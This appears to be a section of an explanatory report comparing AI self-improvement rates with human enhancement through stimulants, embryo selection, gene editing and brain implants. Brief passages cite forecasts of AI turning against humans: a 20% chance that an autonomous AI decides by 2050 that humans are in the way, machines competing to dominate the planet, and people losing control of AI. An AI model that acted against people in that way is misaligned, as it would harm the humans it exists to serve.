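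In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related argument from large companies. He quotes a 2010 essay in which Ramez Naam described Intel as a superintelligence that was already improving itself. Its engineers used computers to design faster chips, which then made the computers they designed with better. Yet Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's. Vinding adds that even these companies are small parts of a world economy on which they depend entirely. If a million times as many agents were suddenly writing software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them.

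Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reply to arguments of this kind in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They accept that better chips already power better tools for designing chips, but expect AI systems to contribute much more to their own successors. As AI takes over more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work. By contrast, Intel's tools got faster, but its engineers were still ordinary people. The reply is convincing for software, where one system can replace another almost immediately, but weaker for the physical economy, where Vinding's point about energy and hardware still applies.

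### Estimates from AI research

Economists now estimate the returns by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The research return, often written as r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. It is a slightly different number from the returns exponent.

The standard model is dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The research return is λ/β. If AI systems do all the research, so that E rises in proportion to A, the returns exponent is 1 + λ − β. The research return and the returns exponent are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so they give the same threshold for explosive growth.

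*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Its central estimates are above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates like these with its own, which is based mainly on how quickly the computing needed to run a model of a given ability has fallen.

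| Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, an earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged the evidence inconclusive but the possibility serious enough to prepare for.

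Chan and colleagues calculated the effect of a return in the middle of this range. Averaged over the three fields, Ho and Whitfill's estimates give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the returns exponent is about 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, based on an estimate by Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At that pace, software improvements alone make training about six times as efficient each year. Progress would be ten times as fast as it is today after about a year and a half. Taken literally, the calculation gives infinite efficiency after about 19 months, so some limit would have to slow progress before then, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

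The estimates could be too high or too low because of problems with the data. Researchers measured the gains while companies were also buying far more computing, and some advances, including the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale, so the return might be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill's count of language papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly than in language research, the true return would be higher.

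Researchers disagree even about the pace of recent progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, half the later estimate of sixfold. Tadepalli pooled four estimates to get about 2.5-fold. He compared this with growth of about 2.4-fold in research staff at leading companies and obtained a return of 1.07. With sixfold efficiency growth, the same calculation would give about 2.1. He found that knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

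Tadepalli also separated two kinds of progress that most earlier models combined. Efficiency is how much research AI systems do with a given amount of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency rises, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability rises, the same number of artificial researchers must cover more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability was 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, but he warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion.

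The capability estimate bears directly on how long people will remain necessary. Tadepalli assumed that very long tasks get rarer with length in a fixed pattern, which he fitted to METR's tasks. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still required people. After ten doublings, which would take three years at the current rate, people would be left with about one ten-thousandth of the work that only they could do at the start. Most real research is messier than METR's tasks, so the share left to people could fall much more slowly.

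None of these figures directly measures how useful greater intelligence is. Most models treat better software as a way to run more artificial researchers. As Tadepalli points out, the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have much impact on the world. If intelligence matters more than the number of researchers, the return could be higher than these estimates. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower the return.

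### Whether computing power sets the limit

Researchers need chips to run their experiments, and a company can add AI researchers much faster than it can build chips. Ho and Whitfill estimated that roughly two thirds of research spending at a frontier AI company goes on computing. In a simple model, 1% more labour therefore yields only a third of a percent more research. This cuts the research return to a third of its previous value and puts all of their estimates below 1. Even if software is improving sixfold a year, the return would be about 1.6 before this correction and 0.5 after it, based on their figures for the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing.

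The returns to intelligence in AI research depend on how easily labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first model, labour and computing were substitutes, so a company short of chips could compensate with more labour. In their second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the two were complements, so a shortage of either would limit how much the other could contribute. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. AI researchers might learn to extrapolate from small experiments.

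AI could outpace people even if a bottleneck limited its progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which labour and computing are complements. In the setting it examines, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, which would still fit a year of today's progress into 12 days. If chips are the scarce input, the advantage also goes to whoever owns the most of them, and a person with an enhanced brain but no data centre would gain little.

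### What AI companies report

If AI were already greatly accelerating its own development, the companies that build it should be speeding up. Google DeepMind has made two statements about this that seem to conflict. The first is in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on its flagship model. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company found no significant overall acceleration of its research, based on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI was writing more than 75% of the production code. The share of code changes that staff left entirely to agents had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, so people still had to work on about 88% of them.

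The company also tracks its Gemini models on an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing.

At the end of November, however, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had sped up model development and improved performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He gave no figure for the size of the effect, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) pointed out.

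Both statements could be true. The index was rising 30% faster than before, and a real acceleration of that size could easily go undetected in six months of noisy scores. Google also released three more Gemini models, and AI may have contributed more to those than to Argon. But the October report is the better evidence, at least for the period up to September, because it contained measurements and Kavukcuoglu was promoting his company's products.

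Other companies have published figures on how much work their AI systems do. At Anthropic, AI did 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March, according to Chan and colleagues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents were still doing less work than the staff. These figures show that the amount of work done by AI is growing very fast, but they don't measure the research return, which concerns how much that work improves the next system.

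### People, countries and leading companies

Data on people are of limited help in estimating the exponent. In Hibbard's forecast, the ratio between people grows only if doubling a brain more than doubles its owner's income. Test scores and earnings cannot show whether it would, because IQ has no true zero. A study can compare earnings at IQs of 115 and 130, but it cannot measure the effect of doubling a person's intelligence. People also cannot yet use their income to buy larger brains, so the data contain no feedback from income to intelligence.

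Chalmers took the difference between Turing and an average person as evidence that a small difference in intelligence makes a large difference to scientific achievement. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design computers, and that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A talent for design seems to be partly separate from general intelligence even among the most able people, so an enhancement that raised one might not raise the other.

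Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and the supply of energy would be the same. People might improve their machines sooner, but many engines and power plants already operate at 15 to 40% of their maximum physical efficiency, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. This limits how much enhanced people could achieve by thinking alone, but not the gap between them and everyone else, who could still lose negotiations and elections to them.

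Countries do have a feedback loop, because they spend income on schools, machines and research that raise their later income. In Verspagen and Kaltenberg's figures, the gap between richer and poorer countries widened between 1950 and 2008. But growth near the top was no faster in the last eight of those years than over the whole period, although these countries had become several times richer. With an exponent well above 1, their growth should have sped up. The figures fit an exponent close to 1 better, with poor countries held back by slower improvement and weak spillovers. Extending this to superhuman minds would be risky, because every country in the data relied on human brains and none could copy its best workers.

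Among AI companies, leads have so far been short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed models by four months. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a rival four months behind has a little over half the leader's efficiency. But on the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculated, after 17 months the leader would be about 24 times as efficient as a rival four months behind on the same path. They warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in this way. Spillovers could prevent this, but only if they sped up along with the leader.

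People would have more trouble keeping up than a rival company would. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They expect this to speed up technology much more than human thought, conversation or learning. They suggest that if technology advanced ten times as fast and people did not change, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. An enhancement that doubled a person's thinking speed would raise that to three hours and twenty minutes.

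## Drugs and genetic enhancement: trials and forecasts

No existing drug comes close to doubling how fast a healthy person thinks. Students and office workers who take drugs to think better mostly use one of three stimulants: modafinil, prescribed for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, or methylphenidate (Ritalin) or dextroamphetamine, both prescribed mainly for attention disorders. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took one of these drugs or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention or self-control.

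The effects are in standard deviations, so a gain of 1 would lift an average person above about 84% of the population. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 and modafinil by 0.12. If IQ scores moved by the same amounts, the gains would be about 3 and 2 points. Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), and modafinil with updating the contents of short-term memory (0.28). The estimate for dextroamphetamine was also 0.21, but results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be zero.

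Even these small figures may be too high. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 papers that lacked the necessary data, and many of those papers reported no effect. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, which pooled 48 studies of 1,409 people, found signs of publication bias in the results for working memory and long-term memory, so journals had probably published too few of the trials with disappointing results. For modafinil, the 19 trials in *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* gave an overall effect of 0.10. Most of this evidence comes from single doses, so we can infer little from it about months of regular use. The gains also don't compound, because one dose doesn't improve the brain that the next dose acts on.

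### Whether weaker performers gain more

A drug with a small average effect could still make people more equal if it mainly helped those who were behind. Stimulants might do this because they raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that carry signals in the brain, and performance seems to be best at a middle level. A stimulant would therefore help someone below that level but impair someone already at it. *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease* described several studies in which healthy people with poor working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, benefited most from drugs that act on dopamine.

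In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, Kirschner, Molla and colleagues (2025) tested methamphetamine on 94 healthy young adults, who earned points by learning which symbols to bet on. The researchers divided them into a weaker and a stronger half based on how well they first played without a drug. The weaker half then averaged 444 points on a placebo and 523 on methamphetamine, while the stronger half averaged 960 and 951. The gap between the halves was about a sixth smaller on the drug, at 428 points rather than 517, but the difference between the halves' responses to the drug fell just short of statistical significance.

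In *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026) gave methylphenidate to 100 people and measured how much irrelevant signs of reward or punishment swayed their decisions. The drug reduced this bias in people with low working memory and increased it in people with high working memory. The same researchers had already found this pattern in the same volunteers, so the second result is not an independent confirmation. Kirschner and colleagues cite an earlier methylphenidate study with the opposite result, in which people with better working memory gained more. The biological explanation is also in doubt because, according to *Neuropharmacology of language*, a brain-imaging study of 100 people did not confirm the supposed link between working memory and dopamine.

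Results were less encouraging on harder problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, asked 40 people to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. Each person did this on a placebo and on each of the three stimulants, in sessions at least a week apart. On the drugs they generally tried harder, but each move added less value to the knapsack. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Their chance of finding the best solution didn't change significantly, and the average value they packed fell slightly.

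People who had used their moves well while taking the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and people who had used them badly tended to rise above it. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to a more random approach, which hurt the systematic players most. The drugs made people more equal in this respect, but partly by making the best performers worse, which doesn't help people keep up with superhuman AI.

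### How embryo selection works

Genetic enhancement could produce larger and permanent gains. The simplest method is to choose among embryos. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of many thousands of people to estimate how much higher or lower people with each common genetic variant tend to score. Adding up these small differences across one person's genome gives a polygenic score, which predicts that person's test result. A couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA to calculate its polygenic score, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score for transfer to the womb.

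The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo, in IQ points, is i × R × 15/√2. The term i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of several random draws beats the average. It depends only on the number of embryos and is 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. R is the correlation between the polygenic score and IQ, so R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and it is divided by √2 because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do.

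Shulman and Bostrom made the best-known early estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed parents could select on genetic differences with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in this formula means a score that explains half of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 11.5 points. No score was nearly that accurate in 2014, and none is today. The table gives the formula's results for their assumption and for two more recent levels of accuracy.

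| Embryos | Score explains 12% (R = 0.35) | R = 0.45 | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (R = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much, since going from 10 to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10, and few couples could produce 100. The gain from selection also rises in direct proportion to R, so a better score helps. With a score that explained a third of the variation, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the gain from ten embryos at 9 IQ points, as an upper bound for the method.

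Scores have improved a good deal. A 2019 article in the journal *Cell*, which Mother Jones (2026) cites, estimated a gain of only 2.5 points from five embryos, which is what a score that explains about 4% of the variation would produce. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who campaigns for genetic enhancement, points in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* to a public score that explains more than 12%. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a paper sceptical of the industry, reports a simulation of 100,000 families in which the gain from ten embryos was 6 points, close to the 5.7 in the table.

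The column for R = 0.45 is based on *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which tested a new score on siblings. Comparing siblings helps exclude the advantages of growing up in a prosperous family, which a score can otherwise pick up and which embryo selection doesn't change. Among siblings, the association between the score and general ability was about 0.45 after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. The score is used in a commercial product, but the findings held up with another predictor built from public data.

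The 7-point gain is an average over many families, and any one child could easily turn out less intelligent than a sibling from a rejected embryo would have been. The gain is also smaller than the typical change in one person's score between two tests a month apart, which is 8 points according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. That comparison understates the gain's importance, because random changes between tests cancel out over time and a real gain would not. But 7 points is still small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

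### Who can buy it now

Parents in the United States can already buy this kind of screening. Mother Jones reports that the startup Nucleus will predict embryos' IQ and their risk of hundreds of conditions for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. Herasight also offers IQ predictions, though its communications director calls it "borderline nonsense" to look at an embryo's predicted score in isolation. Orchid says it doesn't screen for IQ, but it does screen for intellectual disability and autism.

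Besides paying for the test, couples who could conceive without help would have to go through IVF, and those who produce only one or two viable embryos gain little or nothing from testing them. Parents must also choose what to select for. Herasight ranks embryos by expected length of healthy life, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that most customers gain one to four years by following the ranking. The embryo with the highest predicted IQ will often not be the one ranked first, so parents who choose it give up some of those years.

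Equal access wouldn't produce equal gains either. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports that the new score has only 66% as much effect in African Americans as in people of European ancestry. At that rate, a purchase that adds 7.3 points for a family of European ancestry would add about 4.8 for an African American family. Larger and more diverse genetic studies could reduce this difference.

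Buyers have trouble telling a good embryo test from a bad one. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and that companies are under little pressure to disclose the studies behind their products. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that the gain in intelligence is very small. Nucleus replied that the science had "advanced significantly". That is fair for IQ, but the best current figures still imply a gain of only about 6 points from choosing among five embryos.

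Demand is uncertain too. In surveys collected in *Iterated embryo selection*, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom observed that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and rose dramatically afterward.

### Repeated selection and large-scale editing

Much larger gains would require selecting many times in a row. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryo and turn them into eggs or sperm. It would combine these with eggs or sperm from other selected embryos, choose the best of the new embryos, and repeat. Each round amounts to a human generation, without the wait for a child to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten could raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130.

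Benson-Tilsen describes a variant called iterated meiotic selection, which works on cells in a dish. Meiosis shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number to make eggs and sperm. If scientists could trigger it in cells that keep growing, they could select after each shuffle without making an embryo. He estimates very roughly that it would take $100,000 and a few months to produce cells whose polygenic score is 10 standard deviations above the average. Since the score's correlation with IQ is about one third, he expects a gain of 3.3 standard deviations in IQ, or 50 points.

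Neither method works in humans yet. Researchers have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in people. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes are active. Eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of these marks for an embryo to develop normally, and nobody fully understands the pattern or how to produce it in laboratory-grown cells.

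His figure of 50 points also depends on the score remaining accurate far outside the range in which researchers have tested it. No living person has a score 10 standard deviations above the average. Researchers estimated each variant's effect in people with an ordinary mix of helpful and harmful variants. Thousands of helpful variants together might produce less than the sum of their separate effects, or cause illness.

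The alternative is to edit the DNA directly. In early 2025, doctors treated KJ Muldoon, an infant with a rare liver disorder, by altering two of the six billion DNA bases in his genome, according to Mother Jones. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Even if each edit had a 99% chance of success, all 250 would succeed in only about 8% of cells, before counting accidental damage elsewhere in the genome.

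Editing embryos also requires knowing which genetic variants cause a trait, while selecting embryos does not. A polygenic score often relies on a variant that has no effect itself but sits close to one that does, because neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass to a child together. Parents who select embryos using that marker still get the benefit, but editing the marker would have no effect. For most of the genome, researchers don't yet know which variants are causal. Most developed countries also prohibit or tightly restrict editing embryos for reproduction.

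Gene editing in adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but many of the relevant genes act during early development. Benson-Tilsen estimates that adults could gain at most two or three standard deviations, and considers even that optimistic.

### The timetable

A programme to produce large numbers of highly enhanced people would need laboratory-made eggs and sperm, more accurate genetic scores, reliable gene editing or repeated embryo selection, and probably artificial wombs, since there would not be enough surrogate mothers. No laboratory has yet brought even an animal from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. Getting all of this into wide use could plausibly take 15 to 30 years, and the children would need about 20 more to grow up and start contributing to science. Counting from 2026, the first large cohort would begin work between about 2061 and 2076.

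Once the technology existed, more funding could expand its use quickly. IVF with surrogacy costs about $100,000 today, and the cost per birth could stay the same for enhanced children if automation offset the cost of the extra genetic work. A programme spending $1 trillion a year, roughly the scale of current spending on AI data centres, could then produce 10 million children a year, well over twice as many as are born in the United States. The $100,000 does not cover the homes and schools the children would need.

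These people could later spend part of their earnings on producing more people like themselves. The enhanced population would then grow exponentially, but slowly. If each enhanced person paid for three others over a 25-year generation, the population would double about every 16 years. If each paid for ten, at a cost of $1 million, it would double every seven and a half years. This growth would not by itself make each generation more intelligent than the last. Enhanced scientists would have to find better genetic methods to do that, and would then wait 20 years to see the full results.

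If METR's time horizon for AI systems kept growing at its current rate, it would double about 67 times while one child grew up. No trend is likely to continue for that long, but a child conceived this year could catch up with AI only if AI progress stalled almost completely.

Benson-Tilsen has heard this objection often. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), on human intelligence amplification (HIA), he assumes a substantial probability that human-level AI will arrive within ten years and a substantial probability that it will take many decades. He thinks enhancement would be valuable in the second case because people alive today are not capable enough to make such an AI safe. He therefore considers a delay in AI development useful only if people have some way to use the time, and he thinks enhancement is the best way. Mother Jones reports that he sees only about a 20% chance that a fully autonomous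 AI will decide by 2050 that humans are in the way.

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader guessed that strong enhancement was about 50 years away, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone allowed larger changes. Another replied that $200 million to $1 billion might be enough to develop the necessary techniques within five to ten years. Even on this schedule, the first enhanced adults would start work around 2050. The speed of AI progress in 2026 makes Benson-Tilsen's longer scenarios less likely, unless governments or companies deliberately slow it.

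Enhanced people might also make AI arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen favours enhancement overall but devotes much of the essay to this danger. He reasons that very intelligent people tend to like technical puzzles, AI companies pay well, and extra brainpower may do more to make AI capable than to make it safe. If he is right, enhancement could widen the gap between people and AI.

### Castes or a continuum

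How unequal genetic enhancement would leave people depends on how large the gains are and who receives them. Modest gains would be hard to notice among existing differences, and teachers could not sort a class into selected and unselected children. If selection adds 7 IQ points and the parents are otherwise average, a selected child would outscore a randomly chosen unselected child about 63% of the time. With a gain of 50 points, the selected child would score higher about 99% of the time, and the two groups would hardly overlap.

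Benson-Tilsen assumes that everyone will have access to the technology. He argues that restricting it would be unjust and hard in practice, since limiting it to some people would provoke justified conflict. Companies already sell polygenic screening to reduce the risk of disease, so in his view society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over. He also uses the assumption to test his case more strictly, because enhancement would be easier to defend if only well-meaning people received it.

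The assumption leaves out the early stages, when equality may be most at risk. If only rich families can afford strong enhancement for ten years, the children born in that decade will be adults with careers and capital before the next group leaves school. Benson-Tilsen worries that a large early cohort might form a close community, share the same mistakes and win too much trust from everyone else. He also expects that people without enhancement could stop believing they have any say over their future.

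Biology would eventually limit the gap, because an enhanced brain still has to fit in a skull, whereas an upload could use as much hardware as its owner could afford. Benson-Tilsen also cites Algernon's law, the principle that if a simple change would have made people more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. Modern people can avoid some of the drawbacks, for example by eating enough to fuel a brain that uses more energy, but probably not all of them. He would aim for people seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance, and go no further, because larger changes would add needless risk.

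If there is a ceiling of this kind, families who start late can catch up with families who started early, as in the growth models where everyone eventually reaches the same limit. Before everyone reaches it, people would probably differ widely, because parents would buy different methods in different years and children would respond differently to them, and to someone at the bottom this could still feel like a caste system.

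### Sparrow's enhanced rat race

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that steady progress could itself be the problem, even for people who get the best enhancement available. If enhancements improve as fast as phones and cameras do, a person with the best genome available at birth will look outdated within five or ten years, and she will not be able to replace the genes her parents chose for her as an embryo.

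He says people today stay near their peak, relative to others, for perhaps 20 or 30 years. Rapid progress could shorten this to two or three years in their early twenties, before younger people with better enhancements overtook them. They would have to work intensely during those years to prepare for a long decline. Parents would face a dilemma too, because the longer they waited to have a child, the better its enhancements would be, but whenever they stopped waiting, later children would have better ones.

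Sparrow also expects people to regret having chosen too early and to envy those who chose later, especially in a culture that discourages them from accepting their limits. Longer lives would make this worse, because people would spend more years obsolete. Each family would still have a reason to enhance its children, since the children would otherwise fall even further behind. He calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone chooses sensibly but might have preferred that nobody had the option.

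Sparrow accepts that people left behind could still benefit from living among more capable ones, who might cure their diseases and pay more in taxes. But he doubts that the gains would spread widely, because societies have shared the benefits of earlier technology unevenly. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that many enhancements, like literacy, become more valuable as more people have them. Sparrow answers that this is less true when people have generations of enhancement too different for them to cooperate. He is also sceptical that people could be enhanced to be more generous, because those who accepted such a treatment might lose out to those who refused it.

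The argument depends most on the speed of improvement. Sparrow concedes that if progress took decades, people might accept being overtaken, as they accept ageing now. Embryo selection has so far been closer to this slower case. The estimated gain from selecting among five embryos rose from 2.5 points in 2019 to about 5.6 on the best figures from 2026, so a child selected in 2026 would have an expected advantage of about 3 points over one selected in 2019. Iterated selection could change that abruptly. If it added 50 points in its first year of use, children already in nursery school would be far behind those born through it.

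AI is already improving as fast as Sparrow feared genetic enhancement would. Machines could make every child obsolete, including one with the best available genome, long before a younger cohort arrived. This shared obsolescence might reduce rivalry between cohorts, but it would not protect any of them from losing jobs or influence.

Sparrow extends his warning to brain implants, which surgeons may not be able to replace without damaging tissue, and which may work best in the brains of young children. He doubts that people would accept an implant they couldn't upgrade, particularly when a portable device might do much the same job.

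## Brain implants: measured rates and the case for merging with AI

Some advocates of brain implants expect them to join a person and an AI system more closely than any portable device could, so that the two work as one mind. They often call this merging.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, bases his case for merging with AI on bandwidth, the number of bits of information that can pass between a person and a machine each second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he estimated that people communicate less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day. He said an AI system might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, and that dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for it. He thought implants might reach a megabit (a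 million bits) per second within five years.

The daily average is so low partly because people are asleep or silent for much of the day, which a faster link wouldn't change. Even a person sending a megabit per second would still be a million times slower than a machine sending a terabit.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more worried about conflict. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so people and machines would do better as one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" but defined it loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot. More recently he has used milder language. The Nation (2026) quotes his statement in May that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people, not entities that replace them. A better connection between people and AI systems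 wouldn't in itself give them the same goals, so they could still come into conflict.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects that someone will eventually build a superintelligent system unless a world government can police every small group with a computer. If that system thinks a thousand times faster than people do, no group of people using hand-operated tools could compete with it. He therefore wants people and computers to cooperate much more closely, starting with implants that cut the delay in each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps would improve the brain biologically and perhaps replace it through uploading.

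*We have to Upgrade*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, calls for more work on implants and slower progress in AI. Its author guessed that people would need about 15 years to upgrade their minds but would lose control of AI in about six. On those guesses, the upgrade would arrive in 2038, nine years too late. One reader, who had left a doctorate in neuroscience after concluding that enhancement would take too long, replied that delaying AI was easier than speeding up brain research. Another reader gave the 15-year upgrade essentially no chance because nobody had a prototype that greatly improved even a chimpanzee's intelligence.

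Altman has since co-founded an implant company, Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. OpenAI joined its first funding round in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at about $250 million. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the company's long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, using devices that combine biology, hardware and AI to reach much higher bandwidth. OpenAI will help it develop AI models for the research, and expects AI to infer what users intend from limited and noisy brain signals. The announcement contains no performance figures, so for now Merge Labs is evidence only of what investors hope such devices will do.

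### How an implant reads the brain

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which a nearby electrode can detect. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance that shares its title with Altman's essay, describes how Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016 and worked a screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he moves the cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go.

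A decoder is the software that turns spikes into commands. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) explains how one works in BrainGate, a long-running academic trial. The user sees a keyboard on which each letter corresponds to moving a particular finger up, down or into a curl. When the user attempts a movement, the decoder matches the activity in their motor cortex to a letter, and a language model then corrects unlikely words. The decoder learned the two users' signals after they copied as few as 30 sentences.

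A decoder becomes less accurate over time because the signals from the electrodes change. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that it had trained an AI model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity to cope with this drift. Some users went from recalibrating for 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week, according to the company's post, which the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces.

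Implants already record far more information than their users send. VentureBeat's *Neuralink's technology embeds tiny wires in the brain to read electrical pulses* describes an early Neuralink chip with 1,024 channels, each sampled 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample. The chip therefore recorded about 200 million bits a second, while the best users send about 11 bits a second. More electrodes make it easier to distinguish a user's intentions from noise, but they don't increase how much the user has to communicate.

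### How fast the best implants are

Neuralink's figure of 11.32 bits a second, also from October, is its record for moving a cursor to targets on a screen. A user who correctly picked one target out of 1,024 every second would score 10. The company says most able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, which is below its record. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, mouse users averaged about 5 to 6, and users of a non-surgical headband stayed below 0.5. The two tests calculate bits differently, so the record holder isn't necessarily twice as fast as those mouse users.

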